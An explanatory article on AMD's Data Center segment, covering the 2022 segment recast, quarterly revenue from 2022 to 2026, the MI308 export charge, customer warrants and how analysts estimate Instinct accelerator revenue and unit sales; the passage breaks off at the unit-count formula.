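# AMD's Data Center reporting segment and the tracking of Instinct accelerator revenue

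## What did AMD change in 2022, and what did it make visible?

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs processors for servers, personal computers, game consoles and industrial equipment. Two of its product families, EPYC and Instinct, go into data centers. EPYC chips are general-purpose processors (CPUs) that run a server's operating system and most of its software. Instinct chips are graphics processors (GPUs) that customers buy for AI and scientific computing, and rarely for graphics. Instinct revenue would be a useful starting point for estimating how many AI chips AMD sells, but AMD does not report it in its accounts. The closest figure it reports there is the revenue of its Data Center segment, which it introduced in 2022.

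A company publishes revenue and operating income separately for each of its reportable segments. US accounting rules base these segments on how the company's "chief operating decision maker" reviews results and allocates resources. At AMD that person is the chief executive, according to AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2022) for the quarter ended 26 March 2022. A change of segments therefore means, at least formally, that the chief executive has started to review the company differently. Investors get product detail only where the segment boundaries happen to provide it.

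### The old layout

Until early 2022 AMD had two segments, and its data center products were split between them. AMD defined Computing and Graphics as desktop and notebook processors, chipsets, discrete GPUs (such as Radeon gaming cards) and "data center and professional GPUs", which included Instinct. The other segment, Enterprise, Embedded and Semi-Custom, included EPYC server processors, embedded processors for equipment such as cars and firewalls, and the semi-custom chips that AMD designs for Sony and Microsoft game consoles.

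So an outsider trying to size AMD's data center business had to extract one part from a PC segment and another from a console segment, without a dollar figure for either. Executives gave growth rates instead. On AMD's first-quarter results call (AMD, 2022), chief executive Lisa Su told analysts that server revenue had more than doubled in a year and that data center graphics revenue was flat, but she did not give the amounts. AMD's *First Quarter 2022 Financial Results* (2022), the slides for the same quarter, reports that the average selling price of AMD's GPUs had fallen since the previous quarter because data center GPUs made up less of the mix. Instinct sales were evidently large enough to affect the average price of AMD's GPUs overall, but the slide did not give enough information to work out how large they were.

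### From Xilinx to four segments

On 14 February 2022 AMD completed its purchase of Xilinx for $48.8 billion. Xilinx made field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuitry a customer can reconfigure after manufacture, and sold them to data centers, carmakers, telecoms companies and others. For one quarter AMD reported Xilinx as a third segment, which left data center products split among all three.

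On AMD's first-quarter results call on 3 May, chief financial officer Devinder Kumar announced that the company would report four segments from the second quarter: Data Center, Client, Gaming and Embedded. He explained them at AMD's Financial Analyst Day on 9 June. Kumar (2022), in *Accelerating Financial Momentum*, acknowledged that many in the audience "have been asking about it for multiple number of years", and added that this was how AMD viewed its business. He also promised annual results for 2020 and quarterly results for 2021 in the new layout.

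AMD (2022) gave the formal reason for the change in its third-quarter 10-Q, writing that it had aligned its reporting with the way it manages the business "in strategic end markets" and that the chief executive had revised how she assesses performance. Requests from analysts are not a valid reason under the accounting rule. The timing suggests that the Xilinx acquisition prompted the change, since Xilinx's products spanned the old segments.

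AMD first reported results in the new layout on 2 August 2022. In that release, AMD (2022) also restated results for earlier periods to match, which are called recast figures. The table shows where each group of products went.

| Products | Segment in the first quarter of 2022 | Segment from the second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC server CPUs | Enterprise, Embedded and Semi-Custom | Data Center |
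| Instinct data center GPUs | Computing and Graphics | Data Center |
| Xilinx data center products | Xilinx | Data Center |
| Pensando networking chips | Not yet part of AMD | Data Center |
| Desktop and notebook processors, chipsets | Computing and Graphics | Client |
| Radeon graphics cards | Computing and Graphics | Gaming |
| Game-console chips | Enterprise, Embedded and Semi-Custom | Gaming |
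| AMD embedded processors | Enterprise, Embedded and Semi-Custom | Embedded |
| Other Xilinx products | Xilinx | Embedded |

AMD completed a second, much smaller acquisition, Pensando, on 26 May 2022 for about $1.9 billion. Pensando's data processing units take over networking and similar tasks from a server's CPU.

The recast history showed that embedded products made up very little of the combined "data center and embedded" revenue figure AMD had previously used. Kumar was still using that figure in his June talk, putting it at about $1 billion in 2019, or 15% of revenue, and about $4 billion in 2021, or 25%. Until the recast, outsiders had no way to tell how much of it was embedded. For the first nine months of 2021, AMD put recast Data Center revenue at $2,531 million and Embedded revenue at $175 million.

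### The first quarter of 2022 in both layouts

The effect of the change is best seen in the first quarter of 2022, because its results are available in both the old and new layouts. The quarter's 10-Q gives the old-layout figures. The new ones can be calculated by subtracting AMD's second-quarter totals from its totals for the first six months. For Data Center, that is $2,779 million minus $1,486 million, or $1,293 million.

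| Layout | Segment | Revenue ($ million) | Operating income ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Computing and Graphics | 2,802 | 723 |
| Old | Enterprise, Embedded and Semi-Custom | 2,526 | 881 |
| Old | Xilinx (from 14 February) | 559 | 233 |
| Old | All Other | 0 | −886 |
| Old | **Total** | **5,887** | **951** |
| New | Data Center | 1,293 | 427 |
| New | Client | 2,124 | 692 |
| New | Gaming | 1,875 | 358 |
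| New | Embedded | 595 | 277 |
| New | All Other | 0 | −803 |
| New | **Total** | **5,887** | **951** |

The totals agree under both segment layouts, but All Other, the category for costs that AMD does not assign to any segment, differs by $83 million. The difference is a licensing gain from that quarter. AMD counted it in the operating income of Enterprise, Embedded and Semi-Custom in May, then moved such gains to All Other when it redrew the segments. Profit comparisons across the two layouts have to allow for this change, which does not affect revenue.

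On the May call, Kumar told analysts that data center revenue, excluding Xilinx, had doubled in a year. The recast figures show that Data Center revenue rose from $610 million in the first quarter of 2021 to $1,293 million a year later, though the second figure includes some Xilinx products. They also show that the segment's operating margin rose from 18% to 33% over the same period, while Gaming's was 19% in the first quarter of 2022. The old Enterprise, Embedded and Semi-Custom segment had combined server chips and console chips into a single margin of 35%, which included a licensing gain.

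But the new Data Center line combines revenue from EPYC, Instinct and some smaller products, and AMD did not disclose how much came from each. Outsiders have had to estimate the split ever since.

For this one quarter, comparing the two layouts narrows the range for Instinct revenue a little. Subtracting the new Client revenue from the old Computing and Graphics revenue leaves $678 million, which should be roughly all of AMD's graphics revenue, including Radeon cards, professional GPUs and Instinct. The figure is approximate because AMD defines each segment by what it "primarily" includes, and some development services may have moved as well. The same subtraction for the first quarter of 2021 leaves $462 million, which makes the growth 47%. The method seems sound, since Su said on the May call that graphics revenue had grown by "a strong double-digit percentage".

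Instinct therefore brought in less than about $678 million that quarter, and probably far less, because Su also reported record sales of desktop graphics cards through AMD's retail and distribution channel. This bound is weak, since Data Center revenue was $1,293 million and Instinct's share could be anything from almost nothing to about half. Although the new segments added information, they also ended this check, because the subtraction needs figures from both the old and new layouts and AMD stopped publishing Computing and Graphics revenue after the first quarter of 2022.

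The smaller products are less of a worry, at least for 2022. AMD described Pensando's revenue from the acquisition to 24 September as immaterial. For Xilinx there are two rough clues:

- AMD's own embedded business had revenue of $42 million in the first quarter of 2021, and Su said in May that it had more than doubled, which makes at least $84 million. That leaves at most $511 million of the new Embedded line for Xilinx. At least $48 million of Xilinx's $559 million must then have gone to Data Center.
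- When AMD redrew the segments it had to reassign $23.1 billion of goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. Nearly all of it came from Xilinx. Embedded received $21.1 billion and Data Center $1.8 billion.

The first clue gives only a minimum. The second, goodwill, is a poor proxy for sales, but it suggests that AMD expected most of Xilinx's value to come from outside data centers. It seems reasonable to treat 2022 Data Center revenue as EPYC and Instinct sales plus a modest amount from Xilinx.

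### Changes since 2022

By the third quarter of 2025, AMD had merged the Client and Gaming segments, reducing the total from four to three (AMD, 2025). The merger did not affect Data Center.

AMD's description of the Data Center segment has grown longer, though. In 2022 it listed server microprocessors, GPUs, data processing units, FPGAs and adaptive chips for data centers. In the notes to its results for the second quarter of 2026, AMD (2026) added AI accelerators, AI network cards and accelerated processing units (APUs), which combine a CPU and a GPU. These seem to be new products and new names, not products moved from another segment. "AI accelerators" is mostly a newer label for Instinct products, and AMD was already describing its upcoming Instinct MI300 chips as data center APUs in August 2022. Readers can therefore treat the Data Center line as continuous from 2022 to 2026, although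 its product mix has changed a great deal.

AMD bought ZT Systems, a server builder, in 2025 and sold ZT's manufacturing arm in the fourth quarter of that year. AMD reports that arm under discontinued operations, separately from revenue, so it does not inflate the Data Center figures or break their continuity with earlier periods.

Instinct revenue is harder to separate for Helios, the rack-scale AI system AMD launched in 2026, which combines 72 Instinct GPUs with EPYC CPUs and networking. All of those parts belong to Data Center, so the segment total is still correct. But a customer who buys a Helios rack buys EPYC and Instinct together, so an outsider who wants to separate the two has to decide how much of the rack's price to assign to each.

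AMD could report separate revenue figures within Data Center without changing its segments, as it already does for the merged Client and Gaming segment, which has a single operating income figure. In the third quarter of 2026, it reported Gaming revenue of $773 million, about 6% of the company's total (凤凰网科技, *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%*, 2026). Data Center made up 64% of revenue that quarter (Kovar, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, 2026), but AMD still reports it as a single figure.

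## How did Data Center revenue move from 2022 to 2026?

AMD's Data Center revenue grew from $1.3 billion in the first quarter of 2022 to $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though it stalled for most of 2023 and fell in the first half of 2025. The table gives the figures from AMD's quarterly results. Growth compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, and operating margin is operating income as a share of revenue.

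| Quarter | Revenue ($ million) | Growth | Operating income ($ million) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | 1,293 | 112% | 427 | 33% |
| Q2 2022 | 1,486 | 83% | 472 | 32% |
| Q3 2022 | 1,609 | 45% | 505 | 31% |
| Q4 2022 | 1,655 | 42% | 444 | 27% |
| Q1 2023 | 1,295 | 0% | 148 | 11% |
| Q2 2023 | 1,321 | −11% | 147 | 11% |
| Q3 2023 | 1,598 | −1% | 306 | 19% |
| Q4 2023 | 2,282 | 38% | 666 | 29% |
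| Q1 2024 | 2,337 | 80% | 541 | 23% |
| Q2 2024 | 2,834 | 115% | 743 | 26% |
| Q3 2024 | 3,549 | 122% | 1,041 | 29% |
| Q4 2024 | 3,859 | 69% | 1,157 | 30% |
| Q1 2025 | 3,674 | 57% | 932 | 25% |
| Q2 2025 | 3,240 | 14% | −155 | −5% |
| Q3 2025 | 4,341 | 22% | 1,074 | 25% |
| Q4 2025 | 5,380 | 39% | about 1,800 | about 33% |
| Q1 2026 | 5,775 | 57% | 1,599 | 28% |
| Q2 2026 | 6,718 | 107% | 2,103 | 31% |
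| Q3 2026 | 8,546 | 97% | 2,882 | 34% |

By calendar year, revenue was $6.0 billion in 2022, $6.5 billion in 2023, $12.6 billion in 2024 and $16.6 billion in 2025. Revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 was $21.0 billion, more than in all of 2025.

### EPYC growth in 2022 and the flat year after it

Data Center revenue rose 64% in 2022, from $3,694 million to $6,043 million, and operating income rose from $991 million to $1,848 million, according to AMD's year-end tables. AMD credited the growth mainly to EPYC processors. The segment still made up about a quarter of AMD's revenue.

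The fourth quarter of 2022 had an extra week because AMD's fiscal year ends on the last Saturday of December, and this raised the quarter's revenue in the table. Revenue per week fell from about $124 million in the third quarter to $118 million in the fourth, so the slowdown had started before the flat year of 2023. The extra week also exaggerates the drop into the first quarter of 2023, which was 22% in total but about 16% per week.

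AMD attributed the weak first three quarters of 2023 partly to lower demand from companies that run their own servers and to some cloud providers still having EPYC chips from earlier orders. In the third quarter, sales of the newest EPYC generation grew, but a decline in sales of Xilinx's adaptive chips offset the gain. Profit fell much further than revenue, which AMD attributed to a less profitable mix of products and higher research and development spending, much of it on AI. The segment did not yet have much revenue from its AI chips.

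### The MI300 ramp

The MI300 series was the first Instinct generation that AMD sold in large volume for AI. Shipments picked up in the fourth quarter of 2023, when segment revenue rose 43% from the previous quarter. AMD attributed the increase to both Instinct and EPYC.

For the second, third and fourth quarters of 2024, AMD changed the order in which it listed the causes of growth, naming the increase in Instinct shipments first and EPYC growth second. Segment revenue nearly doubled over the year, and Data Center grew to almost half of AMD's revenue. Weak quarters in 2023 inflated some of the growth percentages considerably. The 122% growth in the third quarter of 2024, for instance, is measured against a quarter in which revenue had itself fallen slightly. The segment added between $300 million and $720 million in each of the last three quarters of 2024, which was fast growth but much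 slower than in 2026.

### The dip of 2025 and the MI308 charge

Revenue slipped 5% in the first quarter of 2025 and a further 12% in the second. The second drop was mainly because the US government told AMD in April that it needed an export license to sell the MI308, an Instinct model designed for China, to Chinese customers. AMD also said that customers were moving from older Instinct chips to the MI350 series, which it launched that June. Strong EPYC sales kept second-quarter revenue 14% higher than a year earlier.

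The export rule hurt AMD in two ways that accounts of the quarter often conflate. AMD lost sales, which its chief financial officer, Jean Hu, estimated in May 2025 at about $1.5 billion for the year. It also wrote down chips and purchase commitments for which it no longer had a buyer, and it describes the resulting $800 million as "inventory and related charges". This charge reduced profit but did not reduce the $3,240 million of revenue, so adding the two figures does not give "normal" revenue.

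Adding the charge back to Data Center operating income makes sense because the charge is included in that segment's result. It is not in the All Other category, which consists entirely of share-based pay, amortization and acquisition costs. Without the charge, the segment's loss of $155 million becomes a profit of about $645 million, or 20% of revenue. That is still below the 25% margin in the quarters before and after, as one would expect if lost sales also reduced the margin.

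AMD recorded no revenue from MI308 shipments to China in the third quarter of 2025. Sales resumed in the fourth quarter, after the government had granted some licenses. AMD (2026) reported about $390 million in revenue from MI308 sales to China that quarter. It also reported a $360 million release of the earlier reserve, which is not revenue. AMD had already counted the chips as a loss, and it reversed $360 million of that loss after finding that it could sell them.

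Data Center revenue grew 24% from the third quarter of 2025 to the fourth, but only 15% without the China sales.

The release is close in size to the $390 million in MI308 revenue, which suggests that it mostly covers the same chips that AMD sold. If so, those chips brought in $390 million at almost no recorded cost, and subtracting both amounts from operating income would count the same gain twice. Taking out $390 million once leaves a margin of a little under 30%. The apparent fall in margin from 33% to 28% at the start of 2026 is then mostly an effect of the MI308 and is weak evidence about the rest of the business.

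### Recovery and the growth of 2026

Apart from the China sales, the recovery came from the two main product families, EPYC and Instinct. AMD reported record sales of both on its third-quarter 2025 call. The MI350 series was shipping in volume by then, and its ramp continued into the fourth quarter.

Quarter-on-quarter revenue growth then accelerated, from 7% in the first quarter of 2026 to 16% in the second and 27% in the third. Year-on-year growth fell from 107% in the second quarter to 97% in the third, even though revenue was growing faster, because the second-quarter comparison was with the depressed second quarter of 2025, when AMD could not sell the MI308 in China.

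AMD attributed Data Center growth in the third quarter of 2026 to EPYC demand and the launch of the MI450 series (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). Kovar reported that Su told analysts server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had each more than doubled, compared with AMD's earlier forecast of more than 80% growth. The segment as a whole grew 97%, so the rest of it, including Instinct, must have grown by less than that. The MI450 series, which came with the Helios racks and a list of well-known AI customers, had only just started shipping, and EPYC contributed at least as much to the record quarter.

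Su also linked part of the server demand to AI. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, run ordinary software, and cloud providers were adding EPYC servers to handle that work. OpenAI also chose EPYC processors as the host CPUs for its first custom accelerators, so AMD earns Data Center revenue from some AI systems that use another company's accelerator design.

By this point the segment accounted for all of AMD's growth. Company revenue was $4.1 billion higher than in the third quarter of 2025 and Data Center revenue was $4.2 billion higher, so the other segments' combined revenue fell slightly.

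### Warrants for OpenAI and Meta

The third quarter of 2026 also brought a $1,097 million charge that readers could easily mistake for a cut in revenue. It comes from warrants, contracts that let the holder buy shares at a fixed price. AMD gave one to OpenAI in October 2025 and one to Meta in February 2026, alongside agreements that each cover up to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs. (Buyers of AI hardware often measure orders by the electric power that the equipment will draw.)

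Each warrant covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent a share, according to *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (International Business Times, 2026). The shares vest (become available for the customer to buy) in stages, as the customer purchases GPUs and AMD's share price reaches set targets. Meta's last stage requires a share price of $600 (Colliander, *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, 2026). If both customers exercised their warrants in full, they would together own about 16% of AMD. None of the shares had vested by the end of the quarter on 26 September 2026.

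A warrant of this kind works as a discount because the customer receives something valuable for buying. US accounting rules therefore generally require the seller to subtract the warrant's grant-date value from revenue as it records the sales. If a rise in the share price later makes the warrant more valuable, the increase appears elsewhere in the income statement and does not reduce revenue.

In an invented example, AMD bills $100 for GPUs and the customer earns warrants that were worth $10 when AMD granted them. AMD records $90 of revenue. If the warrants are worth $25 by the end of the quarter, AMD records the extra $15 as a separate charge, and revenue stays at $90.

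The $1,097 million belongs to the second kind of effect. Blackwood gives it as the quarter's change in the fair value of customer warrant liabilities. The charge must fall between operating income and net income, because a new charge of that size within operating income would have roughly doubled the gap between AMD's adjusted and official operating income. The gap was $1,091 million, compared with $1,104 million in the previous quarter, when there was no warrant charge and share-based pay, amortization and a few small items explained all of it. The charge therefore does not reduce the $8,546 million of Data Center revenue or the segment's $2,882 million of operating income, and there is no reason to add it back to either.

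The discount lowers Data Center revenue. The customers earn the warrants by buying GPUs, and the three segments' revenues add up exactly to the company total, so AMD could not have recorded the reduction on a separate line. The size of the third-quarter reduction is unclear, and it cannot be inferred from the $1,097 million, which depends mainly on AMD's share price. The reduction was probably modest, since MI450 shipments had just begun. It should grow as OpenAI and Meta take more deliveries, and from then on recorded revenue will understate what AMD bills them for GPUs.

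The revaluations will probably grow as well. According to Colliander, Hu told analysts to expect larger ones. Because they follow the share price, good news about AMD's chip sales can reduce its reported net income.

### Guidance for late 2026 and 2027

AMD expects company revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, plus or minus 3%, which would be 66% more than a year earlier. It also expects an adjusted gross margin of about 55%, one percentage point lower than in the third quarter, as 凤凰网科技 reported.

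AMD gave no dollar figure for Data Center's fourth quarter, but Su's remarks allow a fairly tight estimate. She expected the segment's full-year revenue to be more than double that of 2025, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call. Double the 2025 total is about $33.3 billion. Subtracting the first three quarters leaves at least $12.2 billion for the fourth, which is at least 43% more than in the third. This fits AMD's company-wide guidance of $17 billion, which would also leave $12.2 billion for Data Center if the other segments stayed at their third-quarter level of $4.8 billion.

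The third-quarter result gives some reason to trust the short-range forecast. In August, AMD forecast about $13 billion for the quarter, plus or minus $300 million, and the result was $13.4 billion, above the top of that range.

For 2027, Su expected company revenue to grow more than 80%, with Data Center making up more than 80% of the total. If AMD meets its fourth-quarter guidance, 2026 revenue will be about $52 billion, so the outlook implies 2027 revenue of more than $94 billion for the company and more than $75 billion for Data Center. In November, AMD expected server revenue to double in 2027, having forecast growth of more than 70% three months earlier. It also expected its data center AI business to grow faster than it had previously forecast.

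These are executives' forecasts, and they depend partly on other companies. AMD needs its suppliers to provide enough wafers, memory, substrates and advanced packaging, and Su acknowledged that it was still working to secure more. Its customers need sites and electricity for roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027. Su told analysts that AMD had planned these deployments with the customers and knew which data centers the GPUs were going to. AMD's inventory rose from $8.5 billion in June to $11.5 billion in September, mainly to prepare for data center orders. If those orders slip, the risk of another write-down will be much larger than it was with the MI308.

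## How much of Data Center revenue comes from Instinct?

Instinct probably made up about 40% of Data Center revenue in 2024, roughly 30% in the second quarter of 2025, and between 33% and 46% in the third quarter of 2026. Only the 2024 figure is based on a dollar total from AMD. For later periods, outsiders estimate Instinct revenue from growth rates and remarks on earnings calls, and their estimates for a single quarter can differ by several hundred million dollars.

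### AMD's dollar figures for 2024

Analysts start from the figures AMD has given for Instinct revenue in particular periods. AMD gave the most useful ones while the MI300 series was ramping up. In late 2023, it forecast "more than $2 billion" of data center GPU revenue for 2024. It then raised the forecast in steps usually given as $3.5 billion, $4 billion, $4.5 billion and $5 billion. Early in 2025, it reported that 2024 revenue had exceeded $5 billion. The Next Platform, a trade publication with its own model of AMD's sales, put the total just above that mark.

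Instinct revenue was about two and a half times AMD's first forecast, so the company's early forecasts were closer to safe minimums than to best guesses. In The Next Platform's view, supplies of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited how many Instinct chips AMD could make more than demand did.

The one good figure for a single quarter comes from Su, who told analysts that MI300 revenue had passed $1 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates AI chip sales. That is at least 35% of the segment's $2,834 million revenue that quarter. It is also consistent with AMD's statement that Instinct was the main cause of the quarter's growth, since segment revenue had risen by $1.5 billion in a year and Instinct revenue had started from very little.

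Instinct revenue was more than $5 billion in 2024, about 40% of the Data Center segment's $12.6 billion. Because the $5 billion figure is a minimum, the true share could be slightly higher.

### What AMD has disclosed since 2024

AMD gave no forecast for 2025 Instinct revenue when it reported its 2024 results, and it does not appear to have published a 2025 total since. It reported $390 million in MI308 sales to China for the fourth quarter of 2025, which was only 7% of that quarter's segment revenue.

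AMD's long-range forecasts are larger and less specific. At its analyst day in November 2025, AMD targeted more than 80% annual growth for "data center AI", its executives' current term for a business that is mostly Instinct. On its first-quarter 2026 earnings call, AMD said it expected to exceed that target and repeated an earlier forecast of "tens of billions of dollars" in annual data center AI revenue in 2027 (AMD, 2026).

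AMD's growth comments are more useful for splitting the segment. The table shows year-on-year growth as AMD's executives described it.

| Quarter | Data Center segment | Servers | Data center AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 22% | Slightly more than GPUs | Similar to servers |
| Q1 2026 | 57% | More than 50% | "Significant double-digit percentage" |
| Q2 2026 | 107% | More than 70% | More than doubled |
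| Q3 2026 | 97% | More than doubled | Record revenue, no rate |

The first row comes from the transcript of an AMD call (AMD, 2025). Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein Research, asked whether servers or GPUs had grown more. Su replied that both had grown nicely. When Rasgon asked again, Hu said, "Directionally, they are similar, but server is a little bit better." Rasgon also suggested about $6.5 billion for GPU sales in 2025, but Hu did not accept that AMD had given that figure as guidance, so it is an analyst's estimate.

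These comments constrain the split because the segment's growth is a weighted average of the growth of its parts:

segment growth = (Instinct's share a year earlier × Instinct growth) + (the rest's share a year earlier × growth of the rest)

AMD publishes total Data Center revenue. With an estimate of last year's split between server and Instinct revenue, and a minimum for server growth, anyone can calculate the maximum Instinct revenue for this year. The least reliable input is last year's split, because AMD doesn't publish it and outsiders have to estimate it.

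### Interpolation and residuals

Three sets of estimates are detailed enough to compare. The third, from Sharma's *AMD postQ* (2026), uses Visible Alpha, an S&P Global service that compiles analysts' forecasts. Figures are in billions of dollars, with the share of segment revenue in parentheses.

| Quarter | Epoch AI | The Next Platform | Sharma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 0.7 (30%) | – | – |
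| Q2 2024 | 1.0 (36%) | – | – |
| Q3 2024 | 1.5 (42%) | 1.65 (46%) | – |
| Q4 2024 | 1.8 (47%) | 1.75 (45%) | – |
| Q1 2025 | 1.3–1.7 (35–45%) | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | 0.8–1.3 (25–40%) | – | 0.9 (28%) |
| Q3 2025 | 1.7–2.4 (40–53%) | – | – |
| Q2 2026 | – | – | 2.8 (42%) |

The Next Platform's entry for the third quarter of 2024 and Sharma's for the second quarter of 2025 are simple back-calculations from published growth rates.

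Epoch AI filled in 2024 by interpolation, meaning that it drew a plausible path between the known points. It took $5 billion for the year and $1 billion for the second quarter as given, assumed a share of about 30% for the first quarter, and let the share climb by five or six percentage points a quarter. Multiplying each share by segment revenue gives four quarters that add up to $5.0 billion. (Epoch AI lists 44% as the share for the full year, but its own quarters make 40%.)

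The other common approach is to subtract estimates for everything else from segment revenue and treat the residual as Instinct revenue. For the fourth quarter of 2024, when segment revenue was $3.86 billion, The Next Platform estimated $1.98 billion for EPYC and $1.75 billion for Instinct, which left $130 million for networking chips and FPGAs. An analyst who trusted the EPYC and small-product estimates could instead subtract those from the segment total to get the Instinct figure. Any error in those estimates then carries over to the Instinct figure. If the EPYC estimate were 5% too low, the Instinct figure would be about 6% too high.

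The two models give nearly the same Instinct revenue for the fourth quarter of 2024 but different growth from the third quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct revenue rose about 20%, which would leave the rest of the segment flat. The Next Platform estimates that Instinct rose only 6% and EPYC 12.5%. AMD's remarks are closer to the second estimate. The Next Platform reports that Su indicated the segment had grown about 9% from the previous quarter, with CPUs growing a little faster and GPUs a little slower. A smooth interpolation misses that kind of slowdown. The difference doesn't change the annual total, but it affects the estimate for the third quarter of 2025, which uses the third quarter of 2024 as its base.

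### Testing the 2025 estimates

For 2025, Epoch AI had no dollar figure to interpolate toward, and it switched from single estimates to ranges. It estimated that Instinct's share of Data Center revenue fell in the first half of the year, because of the MI308 export rule and weak demand for the MI325X (an MI300 refresh with more memory), and then recovered with the MI350 series.

The upper end of the second-quarter range, 25–40%, can be lowered. Su reported record EPYC sales for that quarter, according to AllMind's *AMD Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). If The Next Platform's EPYC figure for late 2024 was right, those sales exceeded $1.98 billion. Allowing another $130 million for the small products leaves less than about $1.1 billion for Instinct, or 35% of the segment. Visible Alpha's figures imply $0.9 billion. Instinct revenue was probably close to or below its level a year earlier, while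 the segment grew 14%.

Epoch AI's table puts Instinct's share of Data Center revenue at 40–53% for the third quarter of 2025, while its text gives 35–50%. The discrepancy suggests how imprecise the estimate is.

Hu's answer to Rasgon implies an upper limit on Instinct revenue. If GPUs grew no faster than the segment's 22%, Instinct's share cannot have risen since the third quarter of 2024. Instinct revenue would then be at most $1.8 billion (42% of the segment) based on Epoch AI's figure for that quarter, or about $2.0 billion (46%) based on The Next Platform's. Rasgon's question seems to have covered growth in both dollars and percentages, so Hu may have meant that the two businesses added similar dollar amounts. That reading raises the limits only slightly, to $1.9 billion and $2.05 billion. Either way, the upper part of the range in Epoch AI's table looks too high, and the range in its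 text is the better guide.

AMD attributed the segment's $1.1 billion revenue increase between the second and third quarters primarily to the MI350 ramp. This is consistent with the estimated rise in Instinct revenue from about $0.9–1.1 billion to $1.8–2.0 billion, which would account for most of the increase.

A model can match the segment total and still be wrong about Instinct, because errors in its Instinct and EPYC estimates can cancel. In early 2025, The Next Platform forecast $8.44 billion for Instinct and $8.52 billion for EPYC that year, a total of $17.0 billion. Actual segment revenue was close, at $16.6 billion, but the Instinct figure was probably too high. Epoch AI's ranges for the first three quarters add up to $3.8–5.4 billion, so to reach $8.44 billion, Instinct would have needed at least $3.0 billion in the fourth quarter, or 57% of the segment, at a time when server sales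 were also strong. Rasgon's $6.5 billion is easier to believe. The Next Platform called its prediction "based on gut as much as hints" and could hardly have foreseen the export rule.

### The first half of 2026

Epoch AI's 2025 range and AMD's minimum for server growth imply Instinct revenue of at most about $2.2–2.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That would be growth of up to 65–70%, which is consistent with AMD's "significant double-digit percentage".

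For the second quarter, Sharma gives data center GPU revenue of $2.8 billion, up 209%, and server revenue of $3.9 billion, up 73%. The article presents these as results, but AMD does not report either line, so they are better read as analysts' estimates. The server growth rate agrees with AllMind's *Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026), in which Su said cloud and enterprise sales had each grown more than 70%. The GPU growth rate is harder to reconcile with the call, because a 209% increase means revenue more than tripled. Su said only that data center AI revenue had "more than doubled", and executives seldom understate growth by that much.

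The most likely explanation is that Visible Alpha's figure for the second quarter of 2025 is too low. If Instinct revenue that quarter was $1.1 billion instead of $0.9 billion, and the rest of the segment grew 73%, Instinct would have grown about 175% to $3.0 billion. This barely changes the estimate for 2026, so $2.8–3.0 billion is a reasonable range.

### A ceiling for the third quarter of 2026

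Su's remark that server sales had more than doubled, which Kovar and 东方财富网 report in the same terms, sets a ceiling for Instinct. Suppose that everything in the segment apart from Instinct was server CPUs. Then the non-Instinct part at least doubled, and whatever remains of the $8.546 billion is the most that Instinct can have earned. In billions of dollars:

Instinct in Q3 2026 ≤ 8.546 − 2 × (4.341 − Instinct in Q3 2025)

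This simplifies to twice the 2025 figure, minus $0.136 billion. Epoch AI's table range of $1.7–2.4 billion for 2025 gives a ceiling of $3.3–4.7 billion. The narrower range of $1.8–2.05 billion, based on Hu's remark, gives $3.5–4.0 billion. Every $100 million of error in the 2025 estimate moves the ceiling by $200 million, so that estimate affects the result far more than any other input.

The assumption about server CPUs is not quite true, because the segment also includes FPGAs and networking products. If those brought in $130 million in the third quarter of 2025 and did not grow, the ceiling would rise by $130 million. The actual effect is probably smaller, because AMD's network cards ship in Helios racks. It is unclear whether AMD counts the EPYC processors in those racks as server sales or as data center AI in its quoted growth rates. The ceiling holds either way, because if they count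 as AI, GPUs make up only part of what remains.

"More than doubled" is also a minimum. Each further ten points of server growth would take more than $200 million off the ceiling.

A second upper limit does not depend on the 2025 split. In its summary of AMD's guidance, 东方财富网 reports that data center AI revenue will overtake server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter, and describes this as a turning point. If so, AI was the smaller business in the third quarter and earned less than half of segment revenue, or under $4.3 billion. This second-hand summary deserves less weight than Su's own remarks, but it rules out the top of the range that Epoch AI's table would allow.

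Su described Instinct revenue as a record, so it must have exceeded the second quarter's, which was about $2.8 billion if Visible Alpha's figure is right. With that as the minimum, Instinct revenue was roughly $2.8–4.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 33–46% of the segment. Instinct revenue may have doubled in a year and still be a smaller share of the segment than in late 2024, because EPYC revenue has grown so quickly.

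### What AMD's forecasts imply

AI is expected to become the larger of the two main Data Center businesses in the fourth quarter, which would require a sharp rise in its revenue. AMD's guidance implies about $12.2 billion of Data Center revenue, so AI would need about $6 billion, at least 50% more than the third-quarter ceiling. AMD expects the increase to come from Helios. If AMD counts whole systems as AI, some of that increase would come from parts of the rack other than the accelerators.

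The same arithmetic gives a rough figure for the "tens of billions" in 2027. On the estimates above, server revenue in 2026 is very roughly $18 billion, and AMD expects it to double. Subtracting $36 billion from a Data Center total of more than $75 billion leaves around $40 billion for data center AI, more than two and a half times the 2026 level. This figure relies on other forecasts, but it is consistent with AMD's expectation that AI will grow faster than servers in 2027.

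## How do analysts turn Instinct revenue into a number of accelerators?

Analysts divide estimated Instinct revenue by an estimated price for each model. With this method, Epoch AI estimates that AMD sold about 480,000 Instinct accelerators in 2024 and about 313,000 in the first nine months of 2025. AMD does not appear to have published unit totals, so analysts have to check these estimates indirectly.

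### The calculation

For each quarter, Epoch AI starts from its estimate of Instinct revenue, splits that revenue among the models on sale, and divides each part by the model's average selling price. Adding up the results gives the number of chips:

units = sum over all models of (Instinct revenue × model's share of revenue ÷ model's average selling price)

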